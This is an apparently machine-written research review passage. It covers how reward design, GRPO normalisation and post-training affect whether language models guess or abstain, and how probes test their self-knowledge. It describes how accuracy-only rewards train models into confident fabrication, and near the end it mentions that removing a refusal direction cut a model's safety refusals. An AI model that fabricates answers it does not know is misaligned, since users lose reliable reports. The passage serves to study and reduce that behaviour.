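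Mohamadi and colleagues have weaker evidence that their models kept their abilities. They gave each puzzle to the puzzle-solving copy trained with a penalty of 1 up to 64 times, until it answered. It solved 92.5% of the puzzles and abstained every time on only 0.5%. The zero-penalty copy solved about 84% in a single attempt. Repeated attempts give the penalised copy an advantage, so this doesn't prove that it was the better solver, but it could clearly still solve puzzles on which it first abstained.

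If a model keeps the same knowledge after retraining, we still can't tell whether it became more willing to abstain or better at knowing when to. Llama already had some usable information for deciding when to abstain before this training. When Wei and colleagues sampled several answers from that earlier model and took the most common one, its errors fell and its abstentions rose as they added samples. Training the model only for accuracy almost eliminated the abstentions.

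Another comparison suggests that penalty training can also improve the model's decision whether to answer. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3.5-4B to state its confidence in each answer, rewarding good calibration, and then used the confidence target to decide which answers to keep. With a penalty of 1, this method got 87.3% of MATH problems right and 7.4% wrong, almost the same as the copy trained directly on that penalty. With a penalty of 10, it got 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong, while direct training got 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong.

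At a low penalty, acting on a reasonable confidence estimate worked nearly as well as direct training. At a high penalty, direct training kept the share of correct answers 20 percentage points higher at about the same error rate, which suggests that the trained model could better judge which answers were nearly certain. None of these studies measured discrimination (how well a model separates its correct answers from its wrong ones) in the same way before and after penalty training, so it is hard to say more precisely how much of the improvement came from better discrimination and how much from acting on existing confidence.

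### Where the guessing came from

These experiments are good evidence that changing the reward can remove a large share of wrong answers. Where researchers checked, the model's knowledge barely changed. But a new reward could also suppress errors that had another cause, so a penalty's success doesn't show that the original reward produced them.

The accuracy-only copies trained by Wei and colleagues come closest to showing how guessing starts. Without documents, Llama abstained on about 15% of the questions in the four sets before this training and on almost none afterwards. Its accuracy rose from 32.1% to 36.7% and its errors from 53.1% to 63.3%, so roughly two thirds of the abstentions turned into errors. An accuracy-only reward can therefore create hallucinations in a model that would otherwise have said "I don't know", although this model was already wrong on more than half the questions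 before the training.

The earlier habit of guessing could have come from supervised fine-tuning on examples that always contain an answer, which doesn't reward guessing in the usual sense. Researchers can test this by changing the labels on the training examples while keeping the questions the same. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studies this possible cause, and Wei and colleagues cite it for the claim that fine-tuning can reinforce hallucination when a model is uncertain.

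Wei and colleagues' baselines include such a test. Llama fine-tuned on the correct answers had an average error rate of 75.2% and an average accuracy of 24.8%. When they replaced the answers to questions outside its knowledge with "I don't know", the rates were 33.5% and 19.9%. The new labels reduced errors by 41.7 points and accuracy by 4.9 points, which is almost the same ratio as the change of reward produced.

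The relabelled model was much less selective on unfamiliar material. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, it abstained 91.3% of the time and solved 2.4%, while the model with the three-way reward abstained 2.7% of the time and solved 84.6%. Part of this failure may come from fine-tuning on short factual answers, because the model that learned only correct answers also solved only 16.3%.

A related approach adds unanswerable questions and treats "I don't know" as the correct response to them. Wei and colleagues place *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) in this group. An accuracy-only reward still favours guessing on answerable questions, so a model could learn to recognise unanswerable questions and still make up facts such as a person's birthday.

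Fine-tuning labels and rewards can both produce guessing, and released models have usually been trained with both. The starting models in these experiments had already been post-trained, and Mohamadi and colleagues point out that the developers of leading reasoning models haven't documented their reward functions. To find out which stage causes the guessing, researchers would have to start from a base model and vary the labels and the reward separately.

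## Why a change of reward can fail to change behaviour

Some attempts at penalty training have produced a model that abstains equally often whatever the penalty. This result may not be evidence against the incentive explanation. A reward affects a model only through the updates that the training algorithm computes from it, and those updates can lose or distort the penalty the experimenter specified.

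### A model that ignored its target

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train one model to adjust to any confidence target, in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. For each training question, they drew a target t at random between 0 and 1 and stated it in the prompt, along with the penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t). They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024, a difficult competition. The model abstained about equally often at every target. It abstained too much at a target of 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, and still gave some wrong answers at a target of 1.

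The penalties did make wrong answers rarer as training went on. The model became more cautious in general but didn't learn to use the number in the prompt to decide whether to answer. Wu, Liu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and their published results stop at training step 60. They blamed noise from mixing so many targets, and instead trained models to state their confidence.

Mohamadi and colleagues had a milder version of the same problem when they trained a single model for all five penalties. The model responded only weakly to the penalty stated in the prompt, and a copy trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better. They suggest that a changing penalty acts partly as noise during training, so the model learns a policy suited to the average.

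### How normalisation hides the penalty

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more specific cause. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can remove the penalty altogether.

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question, two correct and six wrong, with a penalty of λ. The average reward is (2 − 6λ)/8. Subtracting it gives

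correct: 1 − (2 − 6λ)/8 = 0.75(1 + λ)

wrong: −λ − (2 − 6λ)/8 = −0.25(1 + λ)

The standard deviation of the eight rewards is

√[(2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8] × (1 + λ) = 0.433(1 + λ)

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels the factor 1 + λ, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, whether the penalty λ is 1 (a target of 0.5) or 9 (a target of 0.9). Without the division, the scores are +1.5 and −0.5 at the lower penalty, and +7.5 and −2.5 at the higher one.

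The same thing happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome. The table shows the scores for four possible groups, with C for correct, W for wrong and A for abstention.

| Group of eight | Normalised, t = 0.5 | Normalised, t = 0.9 | Average subtracted only, t = 0.5 | Average subtracted only, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 C, 6 W | C +1.73, W −0.58 | the same | C +1.5, W −0.5 | C +7.5, W −2.5 |
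| 2 A, 6 W | A +1.73, W −0.58 | the same | A +0.75, W −0.25 | A +6.75, W −2.25 |
| 6 C, 2 A | C +0.58, A −1.73 | the same | C +0.25, A −0.75 | the same |
| 2 C, 2 A, 4 W | C +1.51, A +0.30, W −0.90 | C +1.10, A +0.89, W −1.00 | C +1.25, A +0.25, W −0.75 | C +5.25, A +4.25, W −4.75 |

After normalisation, only groups with all three outcomes still reward abstaining more at the higher target. He et al. found that these groups were rare and became rarer during training. Eventually, most groups had the same outcome for all eight answers, and the model learns nothing from them because every normalised score is zero.

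In a group with one attempted answer and one abstention, normalisation gives the attempt a score of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, for any penalty λ above 0. The attempt's average score is q − (1 − q), where q is the probability that it is right, so training favours answering when q is above 0.5. If the algorithm only subtracts the group's average reward, the attempt scores +0.5 if right and −λ/2 if wrong, and training favours answering when q is above λ/(1 + λ), as intended. In this simple case, normalisation therefore moves every target to 0.5. That would do little harm in TruthRL, whose main reward has a penalty of 1 and so a target of 0.5 anyway.

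Normalisation is probably not a complete explanation. Wei and colleagues also divided by the standard deviation, yet their separately trained copies of Llama abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose. Each copy trained with a fixed reward, so even a weak effect from the three-outcome groups could build up. It is harder for a single model to learn from the same weak effect how its behaviour should depend on a number in the prompt.

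### Training without the division

He and colleagues removed the division and kept the subtraction. Without the division, a few questions with high targets can dominate the updates and make training unstable, because the penalty is 9 at a target of 0.9 and 99 at a target of 0.99. They therefore multiplied all three rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ and raised b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. At a target of 0.9, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9 at the start of training. By the end, a correct answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9. The scaling doesn't change whether answering or abstaining is the better choice, because it multiplies every reward for a question by the same positive number.

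Two base models, Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, were trained on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 questions from HotpotQA, which supplies passages to answer from. They were then tested on eight question sets in mathematics, science and general knowledge. As the stated target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy when it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. If these rates are pooled across the question sets, correct answers fell from about 55% of all questions to 41%, and wrong answers from 26% to 10%. The model would then have lost a little less than one correct answer for each error it avoided, compared with about two if it had abstained at random.

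An accuracy of 81% is still below the target of 90%, but the change was large. Models trained with an accuracy-only reward, with TruthRL's reward or with the method of Wu, Liu and colleagues hardly responded to the target. Forced-answer accuracy was 57.4%, against 58.2% after accuracy-only training, so the model lost little knowledge with the new method. A model with 4 billion parameters can evidently learn to follow a range of targets, so it is unlikely that the earlier models failed because they were too small.

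He and colleagues also changed parts of the method one at a time. When they restored the division, the abstention rates at targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 became almost identical. Sampling 16 answers per question instead of 8 didn't fix the original method. On HotpotQA, groups with all three outcomes still disappeared quickly. On mathematics, more of these groups remained, but the abstention rates still largely overlapped.

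Keeping b at 1 also produced a null result, even without the division. The rewards are then 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one, so they always differ by 1. Abstaining is still the better choice on the same questions, but the model didn't learn to abstain more at higher targets. With b fixed at 0.5, a clear difference appeared only after about 400 steps. The run by Wu, Liu and colleagues may therefore have been too short to show a difference, although a step may not involve the same amount of training in both studies.

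Each of these comparisons uses only one training run per setting. The result for the division is still fairly convincing, because the model's behaviour changed as the algebra predicts, both when the division was removed and when it was put back.

### When the model never abstains

Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that the model sometimes produces. Jha and colleagues trained Granite on open-ended mathematics problems. Before training, it abstained on 0.03% of them, even though the prompt allowed it to. At that rate, eight answers to each of 8,000 questions would include about 19 abstentions. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the model never abstained.

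A second training run supports this explanation. Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know", and then trained it with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining. Although this reward was lower than before, the model abstained on 39% of the problems, so its initial tendency to abstain mattered more than the size of the reward.

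With this remedy, the model got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong, compared with 66% and 34% after reinforcement learning alone. It lost almost four correct answers for each error it avoided, about twice as many as if it had abstained at random. Replacing answers at random teaches a model to say "I don't know" but not when to say it, and the fine-tuning may also have damaged the model's ability to solve problems.

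Choosing the examples more carefully didn't reliably help. In another version, Jha and colleagues replaced answers with "I don't know" only on questions that Granite had got wrong. The resulting model abstained on just 4% to 8% of medical questions as the reward for abstaining rose from −0.5 to 0.1. Without this fine-tuning, Granite abstained on 78% at a reward of 0. The researchers attribute the result to too many "I don't know" examples, but that should have made the model abstain too often. Whatever the cause, the same model responded strongly to the reward after one preparation and hardly at all after another.

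Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, provide the clearest example of this failure. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in two stages on Natural Questions, without documents to consult. In the second stage, the reward for each answer depended on whether any answer in its group was correct. If one was, correct answers earned +1 and everything else, including abstentions, earned −1. If none was, abstentions earned +1 and wrong answers earned −1.

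Two versions of the experiment had the same second stage but different first stages. In one, the first stage rewarded only accuracy. The model stopped abstaining completely and never started again, even though the second stage would have rewarded it for abstaining. It finished with 55.5% of its answers correct and 44.5% wrong. In the other, half the first-stage questions used the second-stage reward, and the model finished with 42.7% correct, 16.7% wrong and 40.6% abstentions.

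This matters for any experiment on a released model that has already had long accuracy-only training. A short period of penalty training might have no effect on such a model because the earlier incentive worked so well. The experimenter can check for this by counting abstentions in the model's samples during training.

### When the model always abstains

The opposite failure, abstaining too much, is easier to notice. Gao and colleagues also trained Llama with the ordinary three-way reward at a penalty of 1. With 64 questions per update, the model soon abstained on everything. With 128 and 256 questions, accuracy also fell early in training, but less severely.

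They trace the collapse to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, the most common kind of group with any abstentions. In a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, normalisation gives the abstention +2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38, whether the penalty is 0.01 or 9. Encouraging abstention is reasonable on that question, but early in training the model can't yet tell which questions it can answer, so it also starts to abstain on ones it can. Once all eight answers are abstentions, every score is zero and the model stops learning.

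The two-stage method avoids this because its first stage rewards only accuracy, so abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer. Gao and colleagues emphasise that the final model was more accurate than the original, which got 38.7% of questions right. A fairer comparison is with a copy trained on the same questions for accuracy alone, which got 56.3% right and 43.7% wrong. Relative to that copy, the two-stage method lost 0.50 correct answers for each error avoided, compared with 0.66 for the three-way reward and an expected 1.29 for random abstention.

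The rule also favours some guessing. A model with a 10% chance of being right would get at least one correct answer in eight attempts 57% of the time. In those cases the rule punishes abstention, although abstaining would be the better choice if wrong answers carried a penalty of 1.

Constant abstention may also be the correct response to a very high penalty, so experimenters should check whether another policy would have scored more. In the puzzle experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, the copy trained with a penalty of 20 always abstained and scored 0 at that penalty. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.559 when tested at a penalty of 20, so the first copy had failed to find a much better policy. Part of the reason may be the extra deduction for badly formatted or unfinished answers, which made long attempts riskier.

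A collapse into abstention can also be temporary. At about step 80, the copy trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles. By step 300, it abstained on about 10% of them, while its abstention rate on the harder ones stayed above 95%. An experimenter who stopped at step 80 would have concluded that the penalty made the model useless.

### The errors that remained

Correcting the algorithm worked better on some questions than on others. He and colleagues measured overconfidence as the amount by which a model's accuracy fell short of the target t, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. They also calculated an average score in which a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. The table compares accuracy-only training with the corrected method on AIME and on two sets of factual questions that the models had to answer from memory.

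| Model and questions | Forced-answer accuracy | Overconfidence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, AIME | 20.8% → 19.8% | 0.258 → 0.090 | −0.162 → 0.056 |
| 30B, AIME | 26.9% → 27.3% | 0.221 → 0.000 | −0.169 → 0.091 |
| 4B, AA-Omniscience | 13.8% → 14.2% | 0.292 → 0.259 | −0.173 → −0.048 |
| 30B, AA-Omniscience | 18.2% → 20.0% | 0.265 → 0.209 | −0.198 → −0.015 |
| 4B, SimpleQA-Verified | 5.2% → 4.8% | 0.389 → 0.381 | −0.213 → −0.107 |
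| 30B, SimpleQA-Verified | 9.4% → 8.3% | 0.372 → 0.368 | −0.309 → −0.132 |

On SimpleQA-Verified, the score improved considerably while overconfidence hardly changed. This can happen if the model abstains more often but chooses the wrong questions to skip. If the 4B model attempted the same share of questions at every target above 0, its figures imply that coverage fell from about 56% to 29%, while accuracy on the attempted questions rose only from about 7% to 8%. The score was still negative, so abstaining on every question would have raised it to 0.

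The overconfidence measure used by He and colleagues is also flawed because it counts accuracy as zero when a model attempts nothing. A model that always abstains therefore gets 0.45, the same as a model that answers everything incorrectly. The 4B model's 0.090 on AIME is exactly what it would get by meeting every target up to 0.8 and abstaining on every problem at 0.9, so its behaviour may be better than the score suggests.

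He et al. suggest that errors on SimpleQA mostly reflect missing facts, which leaves less room to separate questions the model can answer from those it can't. Consistent with this, when the 30B model was allowed longer responses, its forced-answer accuracy rose from 27.3% to 39.0% on AIME but fell slightly, from 8.3% to 7.6%, on SimpleQA-Verified. A model that lacks most of the facts could still abstain well if it could identify the few questions it can answer. But some of its correct answers may be lucky guesses, which it can't identify in advance however well it assesses its own knowledge.

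There is some evidence that a small model can judge which of these questions it will get right better than the 4B model did. After their first method failed, Wu, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to state its confidence, using only mathematics problems. Its accuracy on the original SimpleQA stayed at about 6%, but the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.561 to 0.704. If confidence were normally distributed with equal variance for right and wrong answers, about 16% of the most confident tenth of answers would be correct. That is twice the accuracy the 4B model achieved when it chose which questions to answer, but far below a target of 50%, let alone 90%.

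The training data may explain part of this gap. Neither half of He and colleagues' data required the model to judge whether it remembered a fact. The model could check its working on mathematics problems, and on HotpotQA it could look for the answer in the passages, although the researchers had sometimes removed the relevant ones. A model could learn to abstain well on both without learning anything about its own memory.

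Training on questions answered from memory seems to help. On Natural Questions, the Llama trained by Gao and colleagues correctly answered 72% of the questions it attempted, compared with 56% after accuracy-only training. But Llama knew far more of those answers before training, so this doesn't show how much the same training would help on SimpleQA-Verified.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The failure to reach high targets looks mainly like a capability limit, because a model that knows so little would have to tell its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly to reach them. The failure to improve accuracy by more than about one percentage point looks more like a gap in the training. Researchers could test this by retraining the model with the HotpotQA questions replaced by questions to be answered from memory, excluding the tested facts. They could also fit a probe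 to the original model's activations. If the probe separates right answers from wrong ones much better than the model's abstentions do, the model has information that the training didn't teach it to use.

### Checks before accepting a null result

A null result is evidence against the incentive explanation only if the training could have taught the model to abstain and the model had some way to choose when to do so. The positive control in the table's sixth row tests the first condition by rewarding abstention on questions that carry an arbitrary visible mark.

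| What to check | Warning sign | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions among the training samples | Almost none from the start | Raise the starting rate with a different prompt or light fine-tuning, and give the accuracy-only copy the same preparation |
| The same count later in training | Nearly every answer is an abstention | Lower the penalty, use larger batches or mix in accuracy-only questions |
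| Scores the algorithm assigns at a low and a high penalty | Identical in most groups | Remove the division by the standard deviation |
| Abstention rates at several checkpoints | Still changing when training ends | Train for longer |
| Separate copies, each with one fixed penalty | The copies differ, although a single model ignores the stated penalty | Treat the null as a failure to follow the prompt |
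| Positive control | The model doesn't learn to abstain on marked questions | Repair the training before testing anything else |
| Discrimination on the test questions, from stated confidence or a probe | AUROC close to 0.5 | Suspect poor self-knowledge, and test on questions where discrimination is better |
| Wrong answers, correct answers and coverage together | Errors fall no faster than under random abstention | Report greater caution, not better judgement |

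## Comparing a model before and after post-training

To study how released models came to guess, researchers can put the same questions to a base model and to each checkpoint saved during its post-training. Retraining experiments show what a reward can do to a model, but not how released models came to behave as they do. Tülu 3 is especially useful for this comparison because its developers released the weights after every stage. They started from Llama 3.1 and applied supervised fine-tuning. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can confirm as correct.

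### What to measure at each checkpoint

Four measurements are needed, all on the same questions:

- forced-answer accuracy;
- calibration and discrimination, calculated from the probabilities of its answers;
- abstention when "I don't know" is allowed, recorded separately for questions the model gets right and wrong when forced to answer;
- the accuracy of a probe that predicts from the activations whether an answer is correct.

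A model can divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and longer sentences that mean the same thing, so the probability of any one wording can understate the model's confidence in the answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence.

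Calibration can get worse without any loss of self-knowledge. Suppose a base model gives a confidence of 0.6 to answers that are right 60% of the time and 0.3 to answers that are right 30% of the time. If post-training raises these confidences to 0.95 and 0.7, the model becomes overconfident but still ranks its answers in the same order. Its AUROC is therefore unchanged, and it could still abstain on the same questions by using a higher cut-off.

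Analyzing abstentions also requires separating ability from willingness. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, measures ability by sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F). The model declines a share H of the questions it would get wrong and a share F of those it would get right, and z converts each share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. The table shows an invented example.

| | Declined, would be wrong (H) | Declined, would be right (F) | Sensitivity d′ |
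|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Later checkpoint, less willing to abstain | 25% | 1.4% | 1.5 |
| Later checkpoint, less able to spot its errors | 25% | 10% | 0.6 |

Both later checkpoints decline far fewer of the questions they would get wrong, but only one has become worse at recognising those questions. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) applies this analysis to a different task, in which checkpoints of Olmo 3.1 32B had to report whether researchers had disturbed their activations. DPO made the model less likely to say "yes" without lowering its sensitivity. The base model answered at chance, as it did on a question with no correct answer, so it may have been unable to handle the question format.

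### Three possible outcomes

| What changes after post-training | What stays the same | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention falls | Forced-answer accuracy and the internal signal of correctness | The model's policy changed: it now answers where it used to abstain |
| The internal signal fades | Forced-answer accuracy | Post-training damaged self-knowledge |
| Forced-answer accuracy falls | – | Post-training damaged knowledge, or the model's ability to express it |

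The incentive explanation predicts the first outcome, although other kinds of training can also change a model's policy. The outcomes can occur together, but the first can occur only if the base model abstains. Base models seldom abstain unprompted, so the prompt may need examples that include "I don't know". Every checkpoint should then get the same examples.

If forced-answer accuracy falls, researchers need a further check before concluding that the model has forgotten something. *Inside-Out* (2025) found that models hold more factual knowledge than they express. In an extreme case, a model knew an answer perfectly but was very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated sampling. To test for this, researchers can have the model compare the correct answer with several wrong ones. If it still ranks the correct answer highest, post-training has probably made the fact harder to produce without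 erasing it.

### Testing a probe on another checkpoint

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) used one of the simplest kinds of probe. The researchers gave a model true and false statements, such as "The city of New York is in the United States", and recorded the activations at one layer for the last token of the prompt. They then subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones to get a direction, t. For a new statement with activation h, the probe computes σ(h·t), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A high value means the activation resembles those for true statements.

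The direction t and h can come from different checkpoints if both checkpoints have the same architecture. Researchers should run the base model's probe on the later checkpoint and also train a new probe on that checkpoint.

| Base probe on later checkpoint | New probe on later checkpoint | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The signal survives in much the same form |
| Fails | Works | The signal has changed form, or the new probe reads something else |
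| Fails | Fails | The signal has faded, or a simple probe can no longer read it |

The middle row is ambiguous because fine-tuning can itself change the activations. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), probes separated honest from dishonest conditions much better after fine-tuning on wrong answers. Across five models, the AUROC started between 0.73 and 0.84 and rose by 0.16 to 0.28. According to the paper, this increase doesn't prove that a representation of honesty became stronger, because the probes may have detected other changes caused by the fine-tuning.

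Researchers also have to choose which answers to run the probe on. Using the same fixed answers for every checkpoint keeps the inputs identical, but the model didn't write those answers. Using each checkpoint's own answers is closer to testing hallucination, but the answers then differ between checkpoints. Running both versions is safest. In the second, researchers can compare AUROC on questions that both checkpoints get right or both get wrong, so that a change in the mix of questions isn't mistaken for a change in self-knowledge.

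A high score can still come from something other than knowledge of correctness, so the experiment needs several controls:

- Train the same probe on randomly shuffled labels. Its AUROC on new questions should be about 0.5. A higher value suggests that information has leaked from the training set into the test set.
- Control for question difficulty. A probe may merely detect that a question concerns an obscure person. Sampling several answers to one question, some right and some wrong, removes this clue because the question stays the same. A probe that reads the activations before the answer should at least outperform a classifier based on the question's length and the subject's popularity.
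- Test on whole topics that were absent from the probe's training data.
- Try the probe on a network with random weights. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B. Four kinds of probe had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 with random weights and 1.0 with the trained ones.
- Use the same prompt for every checkpoint. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that adding an instruction to judge correctness could turn the direction for factual questions almost at right angles to the original one. A chat format used only for the later checkpoints could therefore make an intact signal seem to disappear.

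### Accuracy and confidence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early comparison of this kind. On multiple-choice exam questions, the GPT-4 base model averaged 73.7% and the model after reinforcement learning from human feedback averaged 74.0%. Scores on some individual exams changed much more, rising from 57.5% to 67.5% on the quantitative part of the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, and falling from 72.5% to 66.2% in art history. In separate measurements by OpenAI, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, the model's calibration became worse after post-training. Because the average exam score barely changed, an overall loss of knowledge is unlikely to be the cause, but neither result shows whether GPT-4 became worse at ranking its answers.

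*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. For open questions, a model proposed an answer and then estimated P(True), the probability that this answer was correct, with encouraging results. Anthropic also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one. These predictions partly carried over to new tasks but were poorly calibrated there, which is a good reason to test probes on unseen topics.

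Nakkiran and colleagues extended the comparison to open-ended questions, with more than 650 evaluations of models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every prompt contained five example answers so that base models could follow the required format. Nearly all base models, regardless of size, were well calibrated when they answered immediately, while many post-trained models were overconfident.

Their explanation is that pretraining penalises miscalibration. If a model puts 70% of its probability on answers that are right only 60% of the time, it can reduce its training loss by lowering that probability. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss, but DPO and reinforcement learning don't. Consistent with this, the base Mistral-7B model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that also had DPO.

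Supervised fine-tuning can weaken calibration, though. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that it generally did, and that more training steps made the damage worse in almost all experiments. The worst results came from Alpaca, a dataset with many similar examples. A model trained repeatedly on a small, narrow dataset can become too sure of answers like those in it, so this result and the earlier finding of no harm could both be right. The fine-tuning here didn't reward guessing, so calibration can deteriorate without such a reward.

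*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count of confident errors. It compares five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, and classes an error as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.95. Such errors were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. The table shows how they increased across the stages of Tülu 3.

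| Checkpoint | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8.0% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 11.6% |
| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13.5% |

Confident errors increased almost fourteenfold, partly because the model became more confident overall. The final model gave about four times as many confident answers as the base model, and the share that were wrong roughly tripled. That share would tend to rise even if the model ranked its answers as well as before, because answers that used to fall just below the confidence threshold now pass it.

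Huang and colleagues report that agreement among sampled answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51, close to chance, for post-trained ones. The figures appear in an analysis of errors selected for high confidence. If the 0.51 was calculated on those errors, the selection would have lowered it. Their main results for the five post-trained models suggest that the answer probabilities still contained useful information, since knowing only whether an answer's probability was above 0.95 gives an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.77.

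It is also unclear whether these models lost knowledge. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 52.3% to 41.6% after post-training in the main results, but a breakdown by question set implies that it rose from about 36% to 48%. A fall would suggest that the model lost knowledge, while a rise would rule that out, at least on average. The count of confident errors is therefore better evidence that confidence changed than of why it changed.

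### Abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models abstained on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, and others leave out necessary information, such as a dog's weight in a question about its drug dose. A small language model judged whether each reply counted as an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

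On the Tülu 3 checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning and DPO made appropriate abstention more common in most categories. The main exception was questions with missing context, where abstention fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. RLVR then made abstention less common. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding clear-cut correct answers may discourage a model from handling uncertainty, which is close to the incentive explanation.

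Comparing these results with those of Huang and colleagues shows why abstention and confidence need separate measurements. On the same series of checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning and DPO made abstention more common in most categories, while confident factual errors became about ten times as common. The two studies used different questions, and the wording of a question often reveals that it is unanswerable, but not that the model lacks the fact needed to answer it.

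Models fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Kirichenko and colleagues tested two of these, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, and found that both often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning before giving a definite answer. However, both learned by imitating reasoning written by other models, so their own training did not directly reward guessing. With its weights unchanged, giving s1.1 up to 4,096 reasoning tokens instead of 512 improved its accuracy, but its abstention either failed to improve or got worse. Comparisons before and after post-training therefore also have to keep reasoning effort fixed.

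### Does the internal signal survive?

Du and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether a probe still works after post-training. They trained each probe on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The table shows the probes' accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version, which went through all of Meta's post-training.

| Statements tested | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on Instruct | Base probe on Instruct |
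|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translation | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical elements | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

On Instruct, the base model's probe scored within four points of Instruct's own probe on every set and did better on three. Adding the direction to the activations or subtracting it could also change the models' judgements from "false" to "true" or back, and the base direction worked about as well on Instruct as Instruct's own.

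The same method can detect differences between the two models, as it did for refusals of harmful requests. Removing Instruct's own refusal direction cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%. However, refusals for safety may work differently from abstentions due to ignorance.

These results make it unlikely that post-training erased the models' general ability to distinguish true from false statements. But the statements were simple, and the models judged text they were given rather than their own answers. A model that can recognise a false statement about a large city might still be unable to tell that its own answer about an obscure painter is wrong.

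*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) comes closer to the self-knowledge needed for abstention. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler components, to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises a person, film or other subject. Although the autoencoders were trained on a base model, changing these directions in the chat version made it refuse questions about familiar subjects or invent facts about unfamiliar ones it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Post-training had apparently connected a signal already present in the base model to a new behaviour, refusal. However, the signal only indicates whether the model recognises a subject, not whether it knows a particular fact about it.

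Other studies find a signal that models don't act on. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register that a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain. Huang and colleagues cite *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) among several studies in which activations often separate true assertions from false ones. A probe that can tell them apart doesn't prove that the model can use this information, because the probe learned from labels the model never saw.

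Training the model to use the signal is a better test. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026), the average log-probability of an answer separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.86 in six small Llama and Qwen3 models. Fine-tuning the models to abstain when this signal was low reduced hallucinations, and they withheld about seven wrong answers for each correct one. Training harder on the same questions without teaching abstention had no such effect. The models therefore had usable information that their original training hadn't taught them to act on.

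The evidence is stronger for a change of policy than for widespread damage to knowledge or self-knowledge, but none of these studies made all four measurements on the same factual questions and checkpoints. So the signal could still survive for easy statements but fade for obscure facts, where models hallucinate most.

### Why the comparison doesn't isolate the reward

Even a large difference between checkpoints does not show what caused it. In Naboulsi's study of citations, the estimated fabrication rate for obscure real works rose from 4.78% in base models to 56.66% after the last stage of post-training, but the reward is only one of several things that change between those two points.

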